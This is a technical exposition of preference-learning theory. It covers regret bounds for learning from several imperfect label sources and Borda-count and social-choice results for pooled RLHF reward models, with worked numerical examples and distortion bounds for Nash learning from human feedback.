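Going from one source to 20 cuts the bound by 71% when ω is 10 but by only 13% when ω is 500. Adding sources or lengthening the run also lowers the average deviation at which further sources stop being useful. With five sources and a million episodes, that deviation is 0.00045.

These standards are hard to meet and hard to check. The source with sharpness 0.5 would use up a budget of 45 in about 300 comparisons like the one above. To check a source, a developer would need about 12,500 labels from it on a single pair to estimate its preference probability on that pair with a standard error of 0.0045. That is a quarter of all the labels the five sources supply in the whole run. The developer would also have to know the ideal judge's probability.

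### How a small deviation misleads a naive learner

A natural baseline pools all the labels, fits a reward model by ordinary least squares and acts optimistically, using a confidence set that allows for random error but not for the sources' deviations. Shi and colleagues state that this baseline's regret can be as large as ω√K, or K if that is smaller. With K = 10,000 and ω = 10, that is 1,000, compared with 55 for their method with five sources.

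A simple case shows how the loss can become so large. Suppose the ideal judge prefers response A to the reference 60% of the time and response B to the reference 50% of the time. The only source votes against A in A's first 19 comparisons and follows the ideal judge after that. Its total deviation is 19 × 0.6 = 11.4.

The learner scores each response by its observed win rate plus √(ln K/(2n)), a standard allowance for chance after n comparisons. At K = 10,000, the allowance after 19 comparisons is 0.49. A has won none of them, so its score is also 0.49, while B's stays at about 0.5 or higher. The learner never tries A again, so it never receives the source's later, accurate labels. It loses 0.1 in nearly every remaining episode, or about 1,000 in total.

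More sources make this worse if they all misjudge A at the start. With five labels per comparison, the learner becomes confident sooner and drops A after four comparisons. A total deviation of only 2.4 per source is then enough to cause the same loss.

A learner that knows ω can account for the deviations by adding ω/n to the allowance, because deviations that total ω shift an average over n comparisons by at most ω/n. A's score then stays at 0.6 or above with high probability, and the single-source learner tries B at most about 670 times before B's score falls below 0.6, so the loss is at most about 67. The same calculation gives 46 for a learner that knows its source is perfect, so the deviation adds about 21 to this bound, or nearly twice ω.

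Shi and colleagues don't construct a case like this one. They show that a one-step preference task can reproduce a bandit problem with corrupted rewards, and cite earlier work for the ω√K loss, including *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022). That paper shows that the usual analysis gives an upper bound of this size, which doesn't prove that a learner can lose that much. Its lower bound gives linear regret only once the total corruption reaches about √K, or 100 here. The case above suggests that the ω√K claim is also right for much smaller budgets.

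### Giving uncertain comparisons less weight

Adding ω/n works for A and B because each label affects the estimate for only one response. When responses share features, a single misleading label can shift the estimates for many responses. He et al. solved this problem for a learner that chooses among options with d features and receives a numerical reward. An adversary sees each choice and can then alter the reward, by at most C in total over all rounds.

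In the confidence-set proof, regret is at most about the radius of the set times the sum of the widths, where a width measures how uncertain the learner was about an option when choosing it. Without corruption, this bound is √d × √(dK). Altering an option's reward can move the estimated weights by the size of the alteration times the option's width. Since a width can be as large as 1, the radius has to increase from √d to √d + C, which adds about C√(dK) to the regret.

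He and colleagues instead fit the weights by a regression in which each observation counts with weight

w = min(1, α / width).

Together, the alterations can now move the estimate by at most αC. Setting α = √d/C makes this bound √d, which is no more than the allowance for random error, so the radius no longer grows with C.

The drawback is that the learner gains less information from observations with low weights. When w is below 1, the width equals w × width²/α. The weighted squares add up to about d, so the widths of these observations add up to about d/α. Ignoring logarithms, the total is

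√d × (√(dK) + d/α) = d√K + dC.

With ten features and C = 10, for example, α is 0.32. The first observation in an untested direction gets a weight of 0.32, and observations in that direction get full weight from the sixteenth onwards. This limits the influence of any one false reward while there is little other evidence. The weight doesn't depend on the reward just received, so the method doesn't identify which rewards are false.

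The factor of d on the corruption term is unavoidable, according to a lower bound by Bogunovic and colleagues that He and colleagues cite. The coin-flip example suggests why, since the sources have to hide the better action's advantage only in episodes where the learner tries that action. If the learner tries ten actions equally often, those are a tenth of the episodes, so the same budget can hide an advantage ten times as large.

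Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, apply the same weights to preference labels. In each of K rounds, the learner chooses two responses, and an adversary who sees the true label can flip it, up to C times in total. Regret, measured in reward, is at most about (d√K + dC)/κ, where κ is the smallest slope of the link function. Di and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for general link functions and report that their method beat existing ones on synthetic data.

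For the logistic curve, 1/κ is about 150 if reward gaps can reach 5. A second algorithm by Di and colleagues estimates the slope at each comparison instead of assuming the smallest one. This reduces the factor on d√K from 150 to about 4 but adds a constant to the bound, about 14 million with ten features. With no flipped labels and the other constants set to 1, the second bound is smaller only after about 100 million rounds. The corruption term keeps its factor of 1/κ because an adversary can flip labels where the curve is nearly flat, and there a small change in the win rate implies a large change in the reward gap.

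Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption and Heavy-Tailed Noise*, still list the additive rate d√K + dC for corrupted rewards with well-behaved random error, and extend the approach to rewards with occasional extreme values. Preference labels are only 0 or 1, so preference learning doesn't need this extension. Tani and Futami also point out that the method of He and colleagues needs the same amount of computation in every round, however long the history. Methods for more complicated models often lack this advantage.

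### The algorithm for several sources

Shi and colleagues first average the M labels from each episode. If the sources err independently, the average's random error has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√M). The average also stays within the budget, because the mean of several deviations can't be larger than the mean of their sizes. The problem then resembles learning from one source with less random error and the same ω.

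The algorithm uses weighted least squares to choose the reward function whose predicted win probabilities are closest to these averages. As in He and colleagues' method, it gives less weight to a comparison if the learner was very uncertain about that pair of trajectories.

All M labels from an episode share one weight, so the algorithm never learns which sources are reliable. Suppose that over 10,000 episodes, four sources are perfect and a fifth is always off by 0.05 in the same direction. The theorem as stated gives a bound of √(10,000/5) + 500 ≈ 545, because it applies the same budget to every source and the fifth needs 500. The proof uses only the deviation of the average, which is 0.01 per episode and 100 in total, so the bound for the average is 45 + 100 = 145. Dropping the fifth source would reduce it to √(10,000/4) = 50. Since only the average matters, the errors of two sources that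 are off by 0.05 in opposite directions cancel out.

The learner may also need to find out how its actions change the situation, for example how a car moves after it brakes. The algorithm does this with value-targeted regression. Before each step, it picks a function V that gives a value to every possible next situation, then predicts the average of V after the chosen action. Predicting this average avoids estimating the probability of every possible next situation, which would be wasteful if many of them are equally good. Because the algorithm picks V before seeing the outcome, the observed value of V is an unbiased measurement of the average.

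Misleading labels don't alter these measurements, but they affect which policy the learner runs and so which situations it sees. To limit this indirect effect, Shi and colleagues weight the transition data the same way as the comparisons.

The algorithm estimates each candidate policy's win rate against the reference, adds a bonus for uncertainty about the comparisons and the transitions, and runs the policy with the highest total. Shi and colleagues assume an oracle that solves these optimisation problems. They say the problems are easy for linear models but would need approximate solutions for more general ones.

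Finally, the algorithm keeps only part of its history. It calculates the importance of each past observation, which is the largest share that observation could contribute to the total disagreement between any two candidate functions. It is more likely to keep observations with high importance, and if it keeps one with probability 1/4, it counts that observation four times. This leaves the regression unchanged on average, but the bonus depends on fewer observations, which makes it easier to analyse.

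### Known and unknown transitions

If the transitions are known and the reward depends linearly on d features, the stated bound is d√(K/M) + dω. With ten features, five sources, K = 10,000 and ω = 10, this is 447 + 100 = 547. Single-turn tasks for language models belong to this case, since the model's next token is added to the text. In a conversation, however, the transition to the user's next message is unknown.

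If the transitions are unknown, an episode has H steps and d_P features describe the transitions, the bound becomes

d√(K/M) + ω(d + H·d_P) + √(H²·d_P³·K).

The last term doesn't shrink as M grows, because the learner sees only one sequence of outcomes per episode, and all M sources judge it. If five people watch one drive, the learner can get five opinions of it but only one observation of how the car responded each time it braked.

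The transition term can easily dominate the bound. With d = 3, H = 5, d_P = 3, K = 10,000 and perfect sources, it is about 2,600. Going from one source to five reduces the comparison term from 300 to 134, so the total bound falls by only 6%. The paper's abstract gives the regret as √(K/M) + ω, without the transition term, so its stated gain from extra sources applies only to tasks with known transitions.

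### A gap in the proof

He et al. obtain an additive corruption term because their choice of α removes C from the radius of the confidence set. Ignoring dimensions and logarithms, the squared radius in Shi et al.'s appendix is roughly 1/M + ω. The usual calculation multiplies the radius by the sum of the widths, which is about √K, so the ω part contributes √ω × √K = √(ωK) instead of ω. With K = 10,000 and ω = 10, that is 316, and the bound for five sources would be about 361 instead of 55. The lemma that sums the bonuses attributes an additive ω to the weights, but its proof omits the calculation.

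The gap looks fixable. The weights contain a scaling parameter that plays the role of α, but the proof never sets it in terms of ω. Setting α = √(d/M)/ω, so that deviations can shift the estimate no more than random error does, would give d√(K/M) + dω. For one-step tasks in which the win probability is linear in the features, this already follows from the theorem of He and colleagues, with the averaged labels as rewards. The stated rate is therefore correct in that case and may well hold more generally, but the proof as written doesn't establish it for general reward functions or unknown transitions.

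Another problem is that the subsampling step adds HKε to the general bound, where ε is the accuracy of the approximation. For a one-step task with K = 10,000, reducing this term to 100 requires ε = 0.01. The algorithm can then keep up to about d/ε², or 10,000 × d, comparisons, which is at least as many as there are, so it might discard nothing.

### When no one knows the budget

The algorithm needs ω to set its weights and confidence sets, but a developer can't observe ω. Shi and colleagues suggest using a guess, ω̄. If the true total is at most ω̄, the bound holds with ω̄ in place of ω. If the true total is larger, the only guarantee is that regret can't exceed K.

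They recommend a guess of √(K/M), or 45 with five sources and 10,000 episodes, because this at most doubles the bound for perfect sources. A guess of 1,000 would allow an average deviation of 0.1, but the bound would be 1,045 even if every source were perfect.

He and colleagues prove that some trade-off of this kind is inevitable. If a method's regret on clean data is at most R, an adversary whose deviations total about R/d can make its regret grow in proportion to K. For example, suppose B beats the reference 50% of the time and, according to the labels, A does so 40% of the time. If the labels are accurate, each trial of A adds 0.1 to the regret, so a learner with a clean regret of 45 can try A only 450 times on average. But the same labels could come from sources that misjudge A, which truly wins 60% of the time. These sources deviate by 0.2 in each of the 450 trials, or 90 in total.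 The learner's regret then grows by 0.1 in each of the other 9,550 episodes, or 955 in total.

Shi and colleagues leave to future work a method that achieves the same rates without any information about ω. By the argument above, no such method exists if sources can deviate in response to the pair that the learner chose. For a weaker adversary, who must fix the deviation for every option before the learner chooses, He and colleagues note that they can adapt their algorithm to an unknown total with a method by Wei and colleagues (2022). An annotator with fixed habits is like this weaker adversary. But the total in that result sums the largest deviation over all options in each round, so the annotator's largest deviation counts in every round, even if the learner never chooses a pair that triggers it.

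### Sources that make the same random errors

The factor of 1/√M requires the sources' random errors to be independent for a given pair of trajectories. If the errors are correlated, the effective number of votes described earlier, M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ), replaces M. Five sources with an average correlation of ρ = 0.3 count as 2.3 independent ones, so the chance term is 66 instead of 45. As M grows, the effective number approaches 1/0.3, or 3.3, and the chance term approaches 55, which is still worse than with five independent sources. Treating the five correlated sources as independent would also make the confidence set too narrow by a factor of about 1.5.

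Correlated random errors are different from a shared bias. If five AI judges see the same two responses in the same random order, and each tends to favour the first, their errors are correlated in that episode but cancel over many episodes. If all five favour longer answers, the error returns whenever the lengths differ, and it counts towards ω. We can't distinguish these two effects using only a correlation measured across many questions, such as the 0.391 reported for nine AI judges.

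### Persistent disagreement uses up the budget

The guarantee covers sources that stay within ω whatever policies the learner tries. Suppose a source has fixed preferences that differ from the ideal by 0.05 on some pair, and that this pair can come up in every episode. The source needs a budget of 500 over 10,000 episodes and 50,000 over a million, so the bound grows in proportion to K, and the average loss it allows never falls below 0.05 per episode. A better algorithm wouldn't solve this, because by the coin-flip argument, every learner loses at least 250 in some case when the budget is 500.

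The number of features further weakens the guarantee. With ten features, dω is 5,000, or 0.5 per episode, which is a loose guarantee for a win rate that can only lie between 0 and 1. If the deviation never exceeds 0.05 in any round, specialised bandit methods replace d with √d, according to He and colleagues. The average loss would then be about 0.16.

A source may deviate mainly on poor responses that the learner soon stops giving, which would make its actual total much smaller. But some common habits, such as favouring longer answers, affect good responses as much as poor ones, and a developer has to choose ω before knowing which pairs will keep coming up.

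The budget suits deviations that end or fade. If a new annotator's error starts at 0.1 and shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of comparisons so far, the total deviation is about 20 after 10,000 comparisons. A software fault that reverses labels for a day also adds a limited total, however long training continues.

Shi and colleagues motivate the budget with a different case, in which sources weigh safety, comfort, efficiency, courtesy and timeliness differently. Such differences don't usually fade. Suppose the ideal judge prefers the more cautious of two drives 60% of the time, while a source that cares more about arriving on time prefers it 40% of the time. The source would use up a budget of 45 after about 224 such comparisons, and it would still disagree just as much at the ten-thousandth. Shi and colleagues leave sources with several true objectives to future work. For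 such sources, there may be no single ideal judge from which to measure ω, so its size is not the only difficulty.

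## What a single reward model learns from people who want different things

A developer can pool everyone's labels and fit a single Bradley–Terry reward to them. In the simplest setting, this reward ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. The top-ranked response can be much worse for people on average than another response in the set.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' labels. Most customers have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model receives the answers but not the customers' incomes, so it gives a low score to answers that mention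 the grant. Most customers gain slightly, while low-income students lose advice they need to afford college.

Hidden context also includes the instructions an annotator was following and the random error in a choice. The theory treats all of these alike, so it covers random error as well as disagreement.

### The Borda theorem

An option's Borda count is its average win rate against the other options when a randomly chosen person judges each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward ranks options by their Borda counts. They assume that labels are unlimited, that every pair comes up equally often, and that the model can give each option any score independently of the others.

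The proof starts from the minimum of the loss, where the slope with respect to each option's score is zero. In the earlier example of eight wins in ten, this made the predicted win rate equal the observed one. With several options, the two need to match only in total over all of an option's opponents:

sum over c ≠ a of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = sum over c ≠ a of P(a preferred to c).

The right-hand side is a's Borda count times its number of opponents. Adding σ(0) = 1/2 to both sides, as if a had tied with itself, turns the left-hand side into G(r(a)), where G(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(c)) over all options c. G is the same function for every option and is strictly increasing, so one option has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

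If one option wins every comparison, the loss has no minimum, because raising that option's score always improves the fit. A small penalty on squared scores solves this without changing the ranking, since it only adds another increasing term to G.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* traces the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments and gives a version that doesn't need uniform sampling. If both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, the fitted reward ranks responses by their average win rate against responses from that distribution.

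### A majority with little at stake

Suppose 60% of users value response A at 0.6 and response B at 0.5, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. Average utility is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for A and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70 for B. If everyone always picks their favourite, A wins 60% of comparisons, and the fitted reward gap is ln 1.5, or 0.41, in A's favour. A policy that maximises this reward always gives A, so its average utility per episode is 0.34 lower than if it always gave B, however long it runs.

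Optimising the fitted reward harder lowers average utility. A reference policy that gives A and B equally often has an average utility of 0.53. Training with a KL weight of λ = 1 reduces this to 0.50, and training with λ = 0.1 reduces it to 0.37, because the policy then gives A 98% of the time.

The Borda count goes wrong here because it ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, when people choose without error, an option's Borda count is in effect its average percentile within each person's own utilities. With two options, the minority's preference for B adds the same amount to B's Borda count whether they prefer it by 1 or by 0.01. With many options and roughly normal utilities, a response two standard deviations above someone's mean is at the 98th percentile, so raising it to four standard deviations adds only about two percentile points. Siththaranjan and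 colleagues point out that ignoring strength of preference can be an advantage, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The Borda ranking matches average utility if people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every option and are independent between options. If A then has a higher average than B, A is at least as likely as B to beat any third option. The theorem also requires that small differences in average utility can affect which option wins. The example breaks the independence condition because the people who dislike A also especially like B.

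The failure can occur even when a majority favours the option with the higher average value in every pair. In another example from the paper, with the options renamed, X is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, Y is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and Z is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2. X beats each of the others 60% of the time, and Y beats Z 90% of the time. Yet Y has a higher Borda count than X, 0.65 against 0.60, because Y beats Z so often.

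A different algorithm can't fully solve the problem from comparisons alone. Suppose half of users prefer response B to response A and half prefer A to B. If those who prefer B gain 3 from getting it instead of A and the others lose 1, B is better by 1 on average. If they gain 1 and the others lose 3, B is worse by 1 on average. Error-free labels are the same in both cases, so no method can always pick the response that is better on average, although some methods limit the worst-case loss.

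### Why noisy choices can help

So far, everyone has picked their favourite without error. If users instead follow the Bradley–Terry model with sharpness β, A's win rate in the main example is

0.6 × σ(0.1β) + 0.4 × σ(−β).

| Sharpness β | A's win rate | Response with the higher fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.2% | B |
| 1 | 42.3% | B |
| 5 | 37.6% | B |
| 16.1 | 50.0% | Tie |
| 50 | 59.6% | A |
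| No errors | 60.0% | A |

At β = 5, people in the majority pick A only 62% of the time because they barely prefer it, while people in the minority pick B more than 99% of the time. The majority's weak preferences therefore partly cancel out, while the minority's strong ones count almost in full. Above about β = 16, even the majority's small preference makes their choices consistent enough for A to win.

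When β times the utility gap is small, the logistic curve is nearly a straight line, with σ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4. A's win rate is then about 1/2 + (β/4) × (average utility of A − average utility of B), so the response with the higher average utility wins more often. For β = 1, this approximation gives A a win rate of 41.5%, close to the exact 42.3%. But when labels are very noisy, each one provides little information. At β = 0.1, it takes about 14,000 labels for B's lead to reach two standard errors, compared with about 65 at β = 5.

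Noise in people's choices can also help a reward model favor a compromise. *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which half of people value response A at 1 and B at 0, the other half have the opposite values, and everyone values C at slightly less than 1. If C is worth 0.9 and people choose without error, every pair splits evenly, so all three responses get the same reward. A policy that picks among them at random has an average utility of 0.63, compared with 0.9 for always giving C. With Bradley–Terry choices at β = 5, C beats each of the others 68% of the time and gets the highest reward.

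Only errors that become rarer as the stakes rise have this benefit. If 20% of labels are flipped at random in the main example, A still wins 56% of comparisons. Only β times the utility gap can be inferred from labels, so people who choose more consistently count as if they cared more. If the majority in the example had a sharpness of 50 and the minority 5, A would win with the same utilities.

### Results that depend on the other options

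Suppose three voters rank A first, B second and C third, while two rank B first, C second and A third. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives this example with colours instead of letters. A beats B and C by 60% to 40% each, so it is the Condorcet winner, the option that wins a majority against every other. But B beats C 100% of the time, so B's Borda count, its average win rate against the other options, is (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7, which is higher than A's 0.6.

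Fitting Bradley–Terry to these win rates gives scores of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, but B actually loses 60% of the time. If the developer leaves C out of the comparisons, the fitted reward favours A. With λ = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each response equally often, the trained policy gives B about 95% of the time if the data include C. If neither the data nor the policy includes C, the trained policy gives A about 98% of the time. No voter prefers C to B, so C affects the result only by adding to B's wins.

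Elections have the same problem, but their list of candidates is fixed. Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that annotators see only samples from an unlimited set of possible responses. The developer's sampling method therefore helps decide the ranking. If the compared responses come independently from some policy, B ranks above A only when C makes up more than a fifth of them. The ranking can change during online training simply because the policy stops producing C.

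Language models also tend to give the same answer in many slightly different wordings. Adding three near-copies of A to the example changes the winner again, assuming people are evenly split between copies of the same answer.

| Responses compared | Borda count of A | Borda count of B | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.60 | 0.40 | A |
| A, B and C | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |
| A, B, C and three near-copies of A | 0.54 | 0.52 | A and its copies |

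Each copy of A adds another comparison that B usually loses. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, require that a near-duplicate gets nearly the same reward as the original and barely changes any other response's reward. They prove that standard reward learning fails this requirement, and propose a weighted version that meets it. A response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights. If A, B and C cover equal shares of the space, A and its three copies together have one third of the weight, so B wins as it did before the copies were added.

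The guarantee requires preference probabilities to change smoothly as responses change, and it depends on how the developer measures similarity. Under a poor measure, two medical answers that differ only by the word "not" may count as similar. The weights also don't remove the influence of C, which is not a copy of anything.

Because other options affect the result, annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the three voters who favour A say C is better than B, B's Borda count falls from 0.7 to 0.4 and A wins. Dai and Fleisig consider this less pressing in RLHF than in elections, because there are so many responses and the result is a scoring function rather than a single winner.

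### When scores share parameters

The Borda theorem assumes each response can have its own score, but a neural network computes all scores from shared parameters. As a result, even a response that everyone prefers to another may not score higher. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that this can happen when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, under the Bradley–Terry loss and many others.

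Suppose, for example, that 60% of annotators give two features the weights 1 and 0.1, and 40% give them −1 and 0.1, so everyone slightly likes the second feature. They label three pairs of responses equally often, each pair for a different prompt, and always choose the response they prefer. The features of the two responses differ by (2, 0) in one pair, (1, −1) in another and (0, 0.01) in the last.

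The first response wins 60% of comparisons in the pairs that differ by (2, 0) and (1, −1), and 100% in the pair that differs by (0, 0.01). To predict 60% for both of the first two pairs, the model needs a weight of about 0.2 on the first feature and −0.2 on the second. The responses in the unanimous pair differ so little that their labels hardly change the fit. The final weight on the second feature is −0.18, so the model gives a lower score to the response that everyone prefers.

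### Two objectives in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context using the HH-RLHF dataset, in which some annotators judged which response was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. The prompts largely revealed which instruction applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data under the opposite instruction. They trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

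| Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A model trained on the combined labels scored the harmful response higher in a quarter of the pairs, while one trained on the harmlessness labels alone almost never did. The relabelling was meant to make hidden context matter more, so combining the original labels might have led to fewer of these errors.

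To detect such conflicts, Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. The distribution is wide where the objectives disagree, even with unlimited data. Ranking responses by the 1st percentile of their distributions reduced the rate of harmful choices to 13.4% in one version and 20.3% in another, with helpfulness accuracy of about 66% in both. This method doesn't require a record of which instruction produced each label.

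### The impossibility result for a single reward

The Borda theorem describes the ranking that a single reward produces. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) examines how badly the resulting policy can serve one group. It defines the alignment gap as the difference in score between the best policy for that group and the policy trained on everyone's labels, where the score is the group's own reward minus the KL penalty.

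Let η be the group's share of the labels. With two groups, the pooled win rate for any pair is η times this group's win rate plus (1 − η) times the other's, so it differs from this group's win rate by (1 − η) times the difference between the groups. The rate at which win rates change with the reward's parameters is bounded, so the fitted parameters must be at least some minimum distance from the group's own. A different reward leads to a different policy, and Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the alignment gap must be positive. Their lower bound on the gap increases as the group's share shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive.

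With more than two groups, the result applies to a group that is unusually far from some other group. The proof assumes that rewards are linear in bounded features, that the features vary in every direction, and that every response has at least some minimum probability. It also assumes that one Bradley–Terry reward reproduces the pooled win rates exactly, which is rarely true when groups differ and there are three or more responses. The printed bound is proportional to the difference between groups times 1 − η, but the proof squares this quantity, so it supports only a smaller bound.

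For example, suppose 80% of labels come from a group that picks A over B 90% of the time, and 20% from a group that picks A 10% of the time. A wins 74% of the pooled comparisons. If λ = 1 and the reference policy produces A and B equally often, the trained policy produces A 74% of the time. The alignment gap is 0.10 for the majority and 1.16 for the minority.

If both groups measure reward on the same scale, the policy trained on pooled labels comes within 0.01 of the highest possible average utility, including the KL penalty. The policy that reaches this optimum gives A 79% of the time, and switching to it would increase the minority's gap to 1.32. Any single policy leaves a gap for at least one group. A policy that gives A half the time has a gap of 0.51 for each. The theorem therefore shows that one policy can't be ideal for groups with different goals, but it doesn't show that a single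 reward leads to a poor compromise.

Experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues show how much a single reward model can favour the larger group of annotators. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups, one that wanted answers an elementary school student could understand and one that wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could understand. When the groups were equal in size, a reward model predicted one group's choices 67% of the time and the other's 70%. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the larger group and 42% for the smaller, which is worse than guessing.

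In a test with film reviews, 80% of the labels favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. The policy trained on a single reward wrote positive but long reviews. Max-min training, which maximises the utility of the worst-off group, produced reviews that were both positive and short, so the loss from using a single reward was avoidable.

### Why RLHF can still work

RLHF has worked well on tasks where annotators largely agree, and on those tasks the conflicts in these examples have little effect. Xiao and colleagues (2025) also offer a theoretical reply, which *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) summarises. They show that if only one evaluator labels each pair, RLHF ranks a Condorcet winner first, and follows the majority's choice on every pair whenever those choices form a consistent ranking.

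The Borda theorem explains why. With one label per pair, each recorded win rate is either 0 or 100%. A response that wins all its comparisons has a Borda count of 1, and every other response has a lower count because it has lost at least once. B's advantage in the five-voter example came from combining a 40% win rate with a 100% one, and a single label can't record a 40% win rate.

However, this result concerns the majority of recorded labels, and one label per pair may not represent the population. If a randomly chosen voter labels each pair in the five-voter example, A wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time and B wins both of its 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three responses tie. A reward model also learns from similar prompts together, so single labels on many such prompts can have the same effect as repeated labels on one pair and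 restore the Borda result.

Many developers collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the fitted reward then ranks responses by how many other responses they beat by majority vote, which is known as the Copeland rule. Under this rule, A wins among the five voters. But if everyone chooses without error, A also wins when 60% of users slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B.

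### Low regret against the wrong target

In that two-response case, the labels can satisfy every assumption of the standard regret proof even though users disagree. If each label comes from a new random user, the labels are independent and A wins 60% of the time, as Bradley–Terry predicts for a single reward function that scores A 0.41 above B. The proof therefore holds with the fitted reward in place of R*, and regret against the fitted reward grows no faster than about √K.

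Suppose a learner gives B in 100 of 10,000 episodes before settling on A. Its regret against the fitted reward is 100 × 0.41 = 41, or 0.004 per episode. Its regret against average utility is 9,900 × 0.34 = 3,366, or 0.34 per episode. Settling on A sooner would lower its regret against the fitted reward but raise its regret against average utility.

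## How much average utility comparisons can guarantee

In the earlier example, most users slightly prefer A and the rest strongly prefer B. RLHF on error-free labels learns to give A, although always giving B would earn 1.94 times as much average utility. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) work out how large this ratio can become across all possible populations of users. They find that every method loses some average utility if each user supplies only one comparison, and that RLHF can lose far more than is unavoidable.

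### Distortion

In their model, each user has their own utility u(x) between 0 and 1 for every response x. Users follow a Bradley–Terry model, so they prefer x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The sharpness β is the same for all users. At β = 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

A method's distortion is the largest ratio, over all populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy that the method learns from an unlimited number of users. A distortion of 1 means that the method always finds the best policy. Distortion can exceed 1 because comparisons lack information about utilities or because of how the method uses them. More comparisons of the same kind won't reduce the distortion, since the definition already assumes unlimited users.

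The concept of distortion comes from voting theory, where voters rank candidates without error. Distortion there grows with the number of candidates m, at least as fast as √m even for rules that pick winners partly at random. Bradley–Terry choices avoid this growth because they carry some information about strength of preference. If one user judged every pair many times, the win rates would reveal all the differences between that user's utilities. When each user supplies only one comparison, the labels mix many users' preferences, and some distortion is unavoidable.

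### What no method can avoid

Suppose β = 5 and users compare a long list of responses that includes X. About 2.5% of users value X at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 97.5% value X at 0 and every other response at 0.01. X wins 50% of its comparisons with any other response, because the few users who prefer it nearly always choose it, while the rest have only a weak preference against it. The other responses also tie with each other, since each user values them equally.

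Every label is therefore a fair coin flip, so no method can tell which response is X. The average utility of X is 0.0247, and that of each other response is 0.0098. With ten responses, guessing finds X a tenth of the time, and the best policy has 2.20 times the average utility of guessing. This ratio approaches 2.53 as the number of responses grows.

The logistic curve explains this number. A supporter of X gains 100 times as much from X as an opponent loses, but moves X's win rate only 39.5 times as much, because the curve flattens as the utility gap grows. The ratio of 100 to 39.5 is 2.53. As the majority's small utility shrinks towards zero and the list gets longer, the ratio approaches

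(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a lower distortion from one comparison per user. At β = 5, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best average utility. If people pick the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the bound on distortion is 2.34.

When each user answers several questions, a method could in principle look for people who repeatedly choose X. But the same bound applies to any method that selects a response with probability at most 1/m when that response loses to every other response by majority vote. RLHF and most well-regarded voting rules satisfy this condition.

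### Why winning half the comparisons limits the loss

Gölz and colleagues show that a method can reach this bound by enclosing the logistic curve between two straight lines. At β = 5, a user who values x above y by d chooses x with probability σ(5d). For d between 0 and 1, this probability exceeds one half by at most 1.25d, the tangent at zero, and by at least 0.493d, the line joining the curve's points at d = 0 and d = 1.

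Now write U(x) for the average utility of x. Users who prefer x raise its win rate by at most 1.25 times their utility gap, and users who prefer y lower it by at least 0.493 times theirs. As utilities are never negative, averaging over users gives

(win rate of x against y) − 1/2 ≤ 1.25 · U(x) − 0.493 · U(y).

If x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, the left side is zero or more, so U(y) is at most 1.25/0.493 = 2.53 times U(x). The upper bound derived this way equals the lower bound for every β. A method therefore achieves the lowest possible distortion if its policy wins at least half the time against the best policy, even though no one knows which policy is best.

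### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, finds such a policy without a reward model, by treating the problem as a game. Two players each pick a policy, each policy produces a response, and a random user judges which response is better. A player's payoff is its probability of winning minus its probability of losing. NLHF returns a policy that does as well as possible against the opponent that is hardest for it to beat.

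The game is symmetric, so neither player has an advantage, and the chosen policy wins at least half the time against every permitted opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility. The inequality above then limits the distortion to (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), which is 2.53 at β = 5. This matches the lower bound exactly, and its leading term is β/2.

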